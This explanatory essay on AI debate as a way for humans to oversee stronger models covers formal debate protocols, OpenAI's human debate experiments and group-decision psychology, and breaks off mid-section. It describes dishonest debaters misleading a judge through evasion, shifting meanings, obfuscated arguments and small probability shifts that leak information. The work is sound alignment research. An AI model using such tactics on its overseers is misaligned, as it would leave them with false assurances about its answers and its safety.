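Any debate shorter than six rounds favours the wrong side, because the false answer has the two strongest facts, while the true answer has more facts overall. Kovařík and Carey point out that a judge can sometimes stop early without affecting the outcome. In a five-round debate, the judge could save time by stopping after the second round, but the verdict would be wrong either way, since three more doublings would only bring the odds for the true answer to 1 to 2.

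Kovařík and Carey also model a judge of limited bandwidth, who can take in only part of a fact at a time, such as the city a person lives in before the street. The world in this model contains infinitely many facts, and each argument reveals one binary digit of one fact, halving the range of that fact's possible values. Suppose the first fact can change the answer by at most half of some amount L, the second by at most a quarter, the third by at most an eighth, and so on. Then after N rounds the winning answer is within L/2^⌊√N⌋ of the truth, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. With 100 rounds and L equal to 1, the error is at most 1/1024.

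A single honest debater can achieve this accuracy, whatever the opponent does, by revealing the leading digits of the most important facts first. The coins don't fit this pattern, because the last one matters as much as the first. The ten reassuring facts about the car don't fit it either. The truth is much safer in a short debate if a few facts largely determine the answer and the honest debater knows which ones they are.

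### Facts that people can withhold but not fake

Economists studied a similar problem three decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. Information in their model is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot misstate it.

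With only one party, a sceptical listener may be enough. Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, studied a version of the problem that can be worked through by hand. A seller has a product whose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The seller can reveal the number or stay silent, and wants the buyer to guess high. If buyers took silence to mean average quality, 3, sellers with a 4 or 5 would reveal it. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal it too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 gain nothing by revealing their number, so a buyer who assumes the worst about silence is right. Economists call this process unravelling.

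Unravelling works only if the buyer follows the reasoning to the end. But if there is also a critic who knows the quality and wants the buyer to guess low, even a naive buyer who always takes silence to mean 3 will get every case right. The seller reveals a 4 or 5, the critic reveals a 1 or 2, and when both stay silent the quality is 3. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the listener's need for scepticism and prior knowledge. The zero-sum reward in AI debate is meant to create this opposition.

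When competitors' interests overlap, competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed listener to decide well. For example, two car makers that use the same faulty part might both prefer not to mention it. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some settings, good decisions require both competition and a sceptical listener.

Sheth ran the number game with 173 people, most of them undergraduates. A lone sender who drew a 2 revealed it 25% of the time, compared with 41% when two senders competed to be the one the listener preferred. For a 3, the rates were 71% and 85%. Senders therefore revealed much less than the unravelling argument predicts, though competition brought them closer. With or without competition, listeners were too trusting when a sender stayed silent, and they did better under competition only because they saw more numbers. Each sender had a separate number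 and could not expose the other's, so the competition was weaker than in a debate over shared facts.

The argument also depends on senders losing little by disclosing facts. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when senders lose something by revealing verifiable facts, each may reveal less because the others reveal more, and an extra sender can leave the listener worse off. A debater with a fixed number of turns faces a similar loss, because a turn used for one fact can't be used for another. But in a zero-sum game neither side gains by leaving disclosure to its opponent, so the danger should be smaller than among senders who share some interests.

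A proof that the right side wins does not establish what else the judge will come to believe, because the winner can still choose which true things to mention. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who correctly shows that a bridge is unsafe but selects evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which the judge was not asked about. They analyse a debate in which one side reports many probabilities, and show that it can shift each one by too little to lose the debate, while the information carried by these shifts adds up over the rounds. If the opponent can challenge a lean that persists across many rounds, one such strategy loses almost every time, but the judge has more work to do.

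### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that **the judge is right about every small step** a debater could steer toward. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game is right about 127 of the 128 numbers but believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. There are 31 primes below 128. Alice can falsely say 32, count the extra prime in whichever range contains 91, and win when the splitting reaches 91. If she honestly says 31, Bob can steer the debate to 91 and beat her.

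**The proofs assume that the judge can check the statements that matter.** Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of a document or image too large for the judge to take in, but only if those parts cannot be forged. Kovařík and Carey ignore lies about single features, reasoning that an opponent would point them out and the judge would test and punish them. Milgrom and Roberts rule out false reports. A debate over what a dead witness meant, or whether a policy will work in twenty years, may never reach a claim the judge can check.

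**The debaters can find the best move.** Bob has to know which half of the range Alice is lying about, so he must be able to count primes himself. If he picks a half she described correctly, she can tell the truth from then on and win. If Alice always confined the lie to one half and Bob guessed at every split of the range below 2¹⁰⁰, he would catch her about once in 10³⁰ debates.

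## False arguments whose errors neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, an honest debater who had to guess where a lie was hidden would almost never find it. A team at OpenAI ran into the same problem in ordinary language when it held debates between people in 2019 and 2020, much as Irving and Askell had proposed. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* several tricks that worked for dishonest debaters. New rules dealt with most of them, but no rule dealt with a long, slightly wrong argument that neither debater understood well enough to find the error.

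### Debates over physics questions

The debaters understood a physics problem and the judge did not. Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions that need little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue about whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The correct answer is that it stays the same. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate. A smaller advantage for the right answer might have shown up in a statistical comparison, but they wanted wrong answers to be plainly harder to defend.

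The team had begun with a more conventional experiment. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, would read free-form debates, and the team would compare their accuracy with people's accuracy before reading anything, or after reading one explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers hurried through the task. The team then brought in clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates were still unreliable.

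Dishonest debaters did well partly by being evasive. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Dishonest debaters also tended to break a problem down misleadingly and then make individually true claims about the pieces. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking such a breakdown seemed to do worse than those who set out a case first.

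The team replaced free-form debate with a stricter format. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, each supporting a position with two to four claims that total no more than 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's case, and the other side either accepts an objection or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the sole subject of the next round. The debate narrows until the judge has only a small claim and an objection to compare, and whoever wins that comparison wins the debate.

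### Making debaters commit to what they mean

Claims this short are ambiguous, and dishonest debaters took advantage of that. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the trapped air was already taking up the extra room. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the displacement hasn't grown. When a step was attacked, the debater used the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but the explanation was hard to fit into the space allowed, and judges did not reliably follow it.

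The team's answer was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best defends that step. If it says "the ice alone", the honest debater disputes the step from a larger displacement to an overflowing tub. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If the copy gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

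Developers can save a copy of a language model but not of a person, so the human debaters had to rely on good faith. When an answer surprised the opponent, they went back to the point where the ambiguous phrase first appeared and replayed the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped, and in theory it lets perfect debaters settle a wider range of problems. But they suspected that it leaves the game with no equilibrium. A dishonest debater benefits from agreeing with its own copies while surprising its opponent, and in self-play the opponent is a copy too. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they have no private way to agree on one.

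*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes debaters who stalled by repeatedly steering back to the same question. Under the new rules, a debater loses a few points each time it chooses what to argue about next. Barnes told Daniel Filan on an AI safety podcast in April 2021 that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is will reach it and regain the lost points, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument will keep losing points without finding a mistake.

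Debate also needed a rule for uncertain claims. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score probabilities with a formula that penalizes confident mistakes. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains 0.02 points on the honest one in each of those 98 cases but loses 5.3 in each of the other two, and so ends up behind.

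### "One of these steps must be wrong"

Barnes ran into the remaining problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one pipe than from another. She believed that, friction aside, it squirts equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she appealed to Bernoulli's principle that, at a given height, pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one of the pipes had higher pressure and would therefore squirt water farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

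A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is shorter. But the stricter format was meant to spare judges from comparing large arguments, which they can't do well in a subject they don't understand. Under its rules, an argument stands unless the opponent can point to a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano call such arguments obfuscated. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factors, and supports this by picking a number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can run a primality test, which quickly shows that a number has factors without finding them, and so knows that at least one of the two claims is false. But a debater who could always tell which one, as the ranges got smaller, could factor the number, and neither debater can.

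The honest debater's case also has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and if it is true, the primality test is always right when it says that a number has factors. The dishonest debater can give the same reply the honest debater gave, that one of the parts must be wrong but it is impossible to say which. Every step of the honest argument is correct, and almost every step of the dishonest one is too, because its error appears only in the rare case where the judge checks a range that contains a factor. The judge would have to check an enormous number of steps to tell the two arguments apart.

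Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that failing to find a mistake in a short proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor, because anyone can search the proof but nobody can search every possible factor. They were more worried about physics questions, such as ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They wrote out false arguments for these and saw no easy way to find the error except by going over every step.

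They also wrote out parts of some honest arguments for comparison. Two already had around 30 steps with less than half of each argument written. Where the two sides disagreed about one of the final steps, the widest gap was between roughly 100% and 96%, so a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. They thought that was probably too much to expect of a judge.

An honest argument can get this long because experts usually rely on shortcuts that they have learned to trust through experience but that laypeople can't check. To persuade a layperson, an expert must either justify the shortcut or make the argument without it. AI systems may have the same difficulty. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model relying on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In a debate, the model could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data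 and invite a challenge, but neither debater would remember the data well enough to know which half to challenge.

An expert might still sense that an argument is suspicious. Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that someone had avoided the usual, simpler argument from energy. If the subject were quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like, and most judges will be in that position.

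Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if the honest debater could have found its flaws by looking in random places. That is possible if the argument is short, or if it fails only when it has many flaws. For example, if one bad step can ruin an argument of a million steps, checking a random step has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100,000 steps are bad, checking a random step of a failed argument has at least a one-in-ten chance of finding a bad one.

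The evidence for this is a handful of worked examples, and no one measured how often such arguments succeed. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters can produce them in general. The team had written several, examined them and become pessimistic. Other researchers still took the problem seriously. In 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set out what an argument for the safety of a debate-trained system would need. The requirements included a solution to obfuscated arguments.

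### Writing out every step

The earliest of three theoretical replies, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), requires the debaters to write everything down. It addresses tasks such as drafting a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars but a person doesn't have time to read every page.

Suppose a careful person could settle a question by reading T steps of reasoning. As in the debates over circuits, Alice writes out every step, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the work of solving the problem without a debate. The judge makes a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the honest debater and the judge. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited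 computing power. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does.

Obfuscation doesn't help a dishonest debater here. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors by ruling out possible factors one at a time, Alice would have to write out more than 10³⁰⁰ divisions. If a false argument is short enough to write out, Bob can predict how a person would judge each step and report the first that fails. This assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this assumption may overestimate their ability.

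This protection requires honest debaters to write everything out too. A model that has written a large program would have to explain in advance how and why every part works, including parts nobody would have questioned. The protocol therefore loses debate's original appeal, which was that a single path could stand in for a tree of arguments too big for anyone to write down.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for questions on which people disagree. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice might leave out one study and say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. This version has a weaker guarantee, that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result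 makes the verdict more reliable.

This version also requires that small errors in such percentages have little effect on the final answer. For example, a few mistaken answers in a survey hardly change the share of people who said yes, but a single one changes whether the number who said yes is odd or even. The more sensitive the final answer is to such errors, the more human judgements the protocol needs. The two later protocols rely on a similar condition.

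### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) went back to debates that follow a single path, but gave Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that sub-claim. At the end, the judge decides a small claim directly. Alice gains or loses in proportion to Bob's error, depending on whether she got its direction right.

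Suppose Alice divides the possible values of RSA-2048's smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor is not in it. Bob knows that one range contains the factor but has no idea which, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. For simplicity, suppose that Alice now picks a range and the judge learns at once whether it contains the factor. If she says that Bob's 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. On average she gains nothing, so Bob can defend himself without factoring the number.

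One half of the general result is soundness, which means that a dishonest prover does badly. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward low if she often answers wrongly, and it takes him a limited multiple of her computing effort. That multiple grows roughly eightfold with each sub-claim added to a step, reaching about a billion with ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few sub-claims at a time.

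Another limitation is that the proof constructs Bob's reply by a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires knowing the right answers. The proof shows that a small enough strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it.

Completeness, the other half, means that an honest prover does well. It holds only if Alice can answer every sub-claim herself and her argument is stable. Suppose her conclusion needs all 99 steps of her argument, and every step is correct. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be wrong. He is then off by about one percentage point on each step, but by a hundred on the conclusion. An honest Alice can expose only the one-point errors, so her reward for being right is very small. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of a given size on each sub-claim can never produce an error more than ρ times as large on the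 conclusion. The 99-step argument has a ρ of 99. If Alice instead concludes that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4.

The first version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the others, when it should have used each sub-claim's overall probability. This error made the main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the corrected text appeared in July 2026.

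The guarantee holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, here Alice, commits to a strategy and the other, Bob, then chooses his best reply. If her arguments meet the two conditions on nearly all questions, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly at any such equilibrium. A developer would therefore need to give Bob several rounds of training for each round Alice gets, so that he is always close to his best reply. The guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest strategy works against any opponent.

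### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol on the AI Alignment Forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied in the comments that she was impressed by the mathematics, but she didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020, and she found the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked Barnes why she was unmoved. He wondered whether she had known all along that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case the soundness result would still be news to most people who worried about them, or whether she thought a proof that Bob has a good reply was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem in the 2020 report was how to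 tell those arguments apart from honest ones that look the same, and the new protocol rejects both.

Pfau is right that this is progress, since a judge who rejects a good argument usually does less harm than one who accepts a false assurance that a system is safe. But Barnes's point matters for training, because the protocol gives a model no incentive to report a true answer that it can support only with a fragile argument. Overseers who want all of the model's true answers will miss some of them.

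How much they would miss depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that her honest debaters had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned a counterexample from Christiano, a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing translated texts. Such a model may translate well without being able to give a compact argument that a given translation is right.

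### Checking a random piece of evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a random check. Suppose that everyone accepts a statistical assumption if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If at most half do, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers (two thirds minus a half). Those papers make up at least a quarter of her list of supporters, so if Bob picks a paper from the list at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie. The chance that ten independent checks all miss is at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

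Bob can do this without knowing or even suspecting which papers are bad. But in the 2018 theorem for perfect debaters, he had to know where the false sub-claim was.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single bad paper among the 50 would overturn her majority. A random check finds it only 1 time in 50, and ten checks all miss it about 82% of the time. The protocol therefore also lets Bob claim that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately.

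Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as the ρ of the 2025 paper. To calculate it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total that all the weights can have under this condition. If Alice lists 66 of 99 papers as supporting her, it takes 17 errors to destroy the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or just under 4. If she lists 50, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and the total is 50. Bob then chooses what to check at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

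If each paper's reliability depends on further evidence, the argument has several levels. With 99 sub-claims under each claim and three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 small claims at the bottom. Bob chooses at random which sub-claim to follow, and at each level he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of following a lie. A single debate therefore has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of catching Alice, and about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. The table shows how quickly the chance of catching her changes for more fragile arguments, if she tells as few lies as she can.

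| What the conclusion rests on | Chance that one check finds a lie | Chance that ten checks all miss | ρ³, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the papers | 1 in 4 | 6% | 4³ = 64 |
| 50 of 99 papers | 1 in 50 | 82% | 50³ = 125,000 |
| 99 steps, all of them necessary | 1 in 99 | 90% | 99³ = 970,299 |

Alice has the harder job in this protocol because she has to find an argument that is robust enough at every level and know the right answers to the sub-claims that come up. Bob only has to understand how each conclusion depends on its sub-claims, and the judge decides one small claim per debate. An honest Alice with a robust enough argument always wins. If her original answer is false, she loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels, and Bob can repeat the debate until he is nearly certain to catch her.

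This holds for every question, not only on average. Honesty is also once again a dominant strategy for both debaters, so Bob no longer has to adapt his strategy to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. But their protocol accepts the same arguments as the 2025 one, and it doesn't help Barnes with honest arguments that are long and fragile.

### Why long, fragile arguments stay expensive

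Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can manage with far fewer human judgements. This holds even if Bob is honest and works with the judge, both see the whole argument from the start, and they may question Alice as much as they like. To reach the right verdict 95% of the time, they need human judgements on at least 0.9 × ρᵈ small claims. With three levels, that is 58 judgements when every majority is two thirds, 112,500 when every majority is 50 out of 99, and about 873,000 when every step is necessary.

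The reason is that, if they check many fewer claims than this, there is always some set of claims that they will probably never look at and that would reverse the conclusion if false. They would then see the same thing whether or not the argument was sound, which is the situation Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

Some of these judgements could be Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. Doubly-efficient debate saves the judge's time in this way, since Bob goes through the whole argument and the judge checks only one step. So debate could still work on a long, fragile argument if a model can read all of it. But the work grows with the full size of the argument, and no model could get through one of the enormous implicit arguments that debate was supposed to handle.

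The bound depends on two assumptions that someone might relax. The first is that the overseers can learn about human judgement only by asking for judgements. Mathematicians get much stronger results in related problems by examining the inner workings of whatever answers the questions, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with a person. The second is that Bob has no better way to find an error than to check claims, though real debaters sometimes have one. A mathematician can often tell quickly that a proposed lemma is false, which is why the proof behind the primality test seems more trustworthy than the list of empty ranges.

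Barnes hopes for a protocol that uses this. It would have to let the judge determine whether the debaters would have found an error if there had been one. The judge could then trust some long, fragile arguments after the debaters had looked for mistakes and found none. Li and colleagues likewise ask whether their bound could be avoided because Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, but they don't offer a way to do it.

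Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest requiring debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would catch the errors in many arguments where a single error is fatal. It would not help when nobody can translate such an argument into Lean, as with a long chain of informal reasoning about how a physical system behaves.

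## When one correct person can convince a group

Barnes was fairly sure that the argument about the two water pipes was wrong, but she had nothing to show a judge. Psychologists have studied a related problem since the 1930s. They give a puzzle to a small group, and sometimes only one member finds the answer. The others must then decide whether to believe that member, much as a judge must decide whether to believe the honest debater.

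### Shaw's river puzzles

In 1932 the psychologist M. E. Shaw gave three puzzles to the students in a social psychology class. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. All the missionaries can row but only one cannibal can, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. Twenty-one students worked alone, and the rest worked in five groups of four. The groups solved 8 of their 15 puzzles, while the individuals solved 5 of their 63. Shaw thought the groups did better because their members interacted.

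*Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) offered a simpler explanation. A group of four has four chances to include someone who can solve the puzzle. If each person can solve it with probability p, a group of k includes at least one solver with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Three of the 21 individuals solved a puzzle about jealous husbands, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups would solve it, and 3 of the 5 did. For a puzzle about moving discs it predicts 33%, and 2 of the 5 groups succeeded. With so few groups, these differences between prediction and result could easily be due to chance. The missionaries puzzle doesn't fit the formula. No individual solved it, so the formula predicts that no group would, but three did.

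Groups can also succeed by combining what their members know. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the husbands puzzle wrong, but none of the groups did. Lorge and Solomon imagined a two-stage puzzle and a population in which 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither. If a group succeeds whenever its members can do both stages between them, 61% of groups of four would succeed, close to the 60% in Shaw's experiment. Lorge and Solomon chose these percentages to match her result, so this shows only that pooling could explain it. A debate can't rely on pooling, because a dishonest debater has no reason to supply the part of the solution that the honest one is missing.

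Lorge and Solomon's first formula counts a group as successful whenever one member can solve the puzzle. It therefore also assumes that the other three always recognise her solution and give up their own, which Lorge and Solomon did not test.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who ran group experiments for several decades, studied when people recognise a correct solution. In 1980 he distinguished intellective tasks from judgmental ones. An intellective task, such as an algebra problem, has an answer that people can show to be correct. A judgmental task, such as choosing the best painting in an exhibition, has no such answer, and a group completes it by reaching agreement. Most tasks fall in between, so *Group Cognition*, a 2013 review by Levine and Smith, treats demonstrability as a matter of degree. Demonstrability is the extent to which someone can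 show people who did not find the correct answer that it is correct.

Levine and Smith use the example of brewers trying out recipes. If everyone agrees on which of two beers tastes better, the comparison is demonstrable. But nobody can demonstrate that a beer is the best possible, because an untried recipe might be better. A judge choosing between two debaters' answers only needs to know which answer is better.

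In 1986 Laughlin and his co-author Ellis set out four conditions for a fully demonstrable answer:

1. The group agrees on a system for working out the answer, such as algebra.
2. The group has enough information to work out the answer within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and is able and willing to demonstrate it.
4. The other members can recognise the correct answer when someone presents it.

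The debaters and the judge share **an agreed system** for working out how many primes there are below 16. They have no such system for deciding where to have dinner, so a dishonest debater can insist that price matters more than taste, and no calculation will settle whether it does.

Demonstrating an answer requires **enough information**. For example, nobody can demonstrate the result of a coin toss that the judge never sees. When debaters can read a text that the judge can't, they can demonstrate the answer only if the rules let them reveal genuine passages from the text and a few passages are enough to show that the answer is correct.

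**A member who can demonstrate the answer.** Training makes the honest debater willing to demonstrate the answer, because it rewards winning. It is harder to ensure that the debater can do so. Barnes knew which answer was right but could not demonstrate it, and a debater's demonstration may not fit within a 250-character limit.

The listeners must be able to recognise a correct answer, and this is where AI debate differs most from the group experiments. Students in a group are roughly equals, and one who fails to solve an algebra problem usually knows enough algebra to follow the solution. The judge in an AI debate is weaker than the debaters by design, and the gap will grow if the debaters improve and the judge does not.

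These conditions also don't account for an opponent. The members of Laughlin's groups were working together to find the right answer. Levine and Smith point out that people who compete with one another may withhold a demonstrably correct answer or spread false information, as a dishonest debater would. This matters little if the judge can verify the answer independently, but much more if the judge merely finds it more plausible than the alternatives, because an opponent can try to make an alternative sound plausible.

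### From correct members to correct groups

In 1973 the psychologist Davis devised a way to describe how groups turn their members' answers into one. A social decision scheme gives, for each number r of members who start with the correct answer, the probability d(r) that the group ends up with it. If each of n members is independently correct with probability p, the group is correct with probability

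Σ C(n, r) × pʳ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʳ × d(r),

where the sum runs from r = 0 to r = n, and C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r members out of n.

Under the scheme called "truth wins", d(r) is 1 if at least one member is correct and 0 otherwise, which gives Lorge and Solomon's formula. Under "truth-supported wins", a correct member needs one supporter, so d(r) is 1 only if r is at least 2. Under majority rule in a group of five, r must be at least 3.

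Suppose that five people each solve a problem with probability 0.3. The chance that none of them solves it is 0.7⁵, or 0.168, so under truth wins the group succeeds 83% of the time. The chance that exactly one solves it is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or 0.360. If a solver with no supporter can't convince the group, the success rate drops to 47%. The chance that exactly two solve it is 0.309, and if those groups fail too, the success rate drops to 16%.

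| Chance that one person is correct | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 97% | 84% |

The scheme matters most when few people can find the answer, which is also when overseers most need help. AI debate depends on something like "truth wins", because the honest debater argues alone. The dishonest debater also argues alone, so the honest one is at least better placed than a student who faces four mistaken classmates.

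### Which scheme fits which task

In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) gave 501 high school girls the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that links several others, and the Otis test of general mental ability. The girls took both tests alone, then again either in groups of four or, as a control, alone. Of ten schemes, "truth wins" best fitted the groups' results on the Remote Associates Test. A girl who thinks of "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" only has to say it, and the others can see that it works.

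On the Otis test, groups in which three or four girls knew the answer followed the "truth-supported wins" rule. Groups in which two girls or none knew it also improved somewhat by working together, but a girl who alone knew the answer faced strong pressure to conform. The same girls had recognised correct answers from a single member on the other test, so the difference must lie in the task.

Later experiments followed a similar pattern. According to Levine and Smith, "truth wins" describes how groups solve algebra problems, puzzles whose solution is obvious once someone states it, and puzzles about moving objects, like Shaw's. "Truth-supported wins" describes how they answer questions about vocabulary, analogies and general knowledge. A student who knows that "lugubrious" means mournful can't prove it from anything the others know, but a second student who remembers the same meaning is evidence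 that the first is right. Tasks that rest mostly on judgment, including many jury decisions, tend to follow majority rule.

Truth wins can fit most of a study's group answers even when a lone correct member usually fails to convince the group. For *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), Massolo and Traversi asked 115 Argentine students whether the conclusions of eight syllogisms followed logically, first alone and then in groups of four or five. Truth wins fitted 79% of the 192 group answers, truth-supported wins 77% and majority rule 69%, so Massolo and Traversi concluded that truth wins described the groups best. But when only one member had been right beforehand, the group answered correctly just 27% of the time, whereas truth wins predicts 100%. Truth wins still had the best overall fit because most groups had either several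 correct members or none.

Three quarters of the failures by groups with one correct member came from a single invalid syllogism with a believable conclusion. The students apparently had trouble rejecting an argument for something they already believed. Irving and colleagues worry about the same problem in a judge who starts with a false belief, and here it arose in logic, which has exact rules.

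Some of the lone correct members may also have been guessing. With only two possible answers, a student can be right without having any reason to offer the others, so 27% probably understates how often a student who understood the syllogism would have convinced them. The honest debater can also lack a reason to offer, since experimenters assign it the correct answer whether or not it can explain it. Groups do much better on the Wason selection task, a harder logic puzzle about testing a rule.

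In Massolo and Traversi's second study, 111 students judged arguments with the same logical forms but with conclusions for or against abortion. Majority rule now described 48% of the correct group answers, and "truth wins" described 21%. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members were trying to persuade others of their views on abortion instead of discussing the logic, though they call this explanation highly speculative. But lone correct members prevailed in 7 of 17 cases, a higher rate than in the first study, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. These numbers are small, and 92% of the students supported abortion rights, so most groups had little to disagree about on that issue.

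Another test of how far discussion helps used general knowledge. In *Getting it right*, Burdea and Woon (2025) had 250 students vote in groups of five on whether political and historical statements were true. One statement was that the US public debt more than doubled while Ronald Reagan was president. Some groups could chat in writing for up to three minutes before voting.

| Statements | Groups correct without chat | Groups correct with chat |
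|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 44% |

On hard statements, which fewer than 40% of students had judged correctly beforehand, chatting doubled the groups' accuracy to 44%. In the transcripts, students shared related facts and worked through the question together. But without chat, a third of the individual votes on these statements were correct. If those votes were spread at random, about 86% of groups would have had at least one correct member, so accuracy would have been far higher than 44% if one correct member could always convince the group. On easy statements, nearly every group must have had a correct member, yet 17% of groups still answered wrongly after chatting.

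### Rejecting a wrong rule and recognising the right one

Some tasks have a demonstrable part and a judgmental part. In Laughlin's rule-induction experiments, the experimenter thinks of a rule about playing cards, such as "diamonds", and lays down a card that fits it, such as the four of diamonds. Each group member writes down a guess. The group then agrees on a guess and chooses another card, and the experimenter says whether that card fits the rule.

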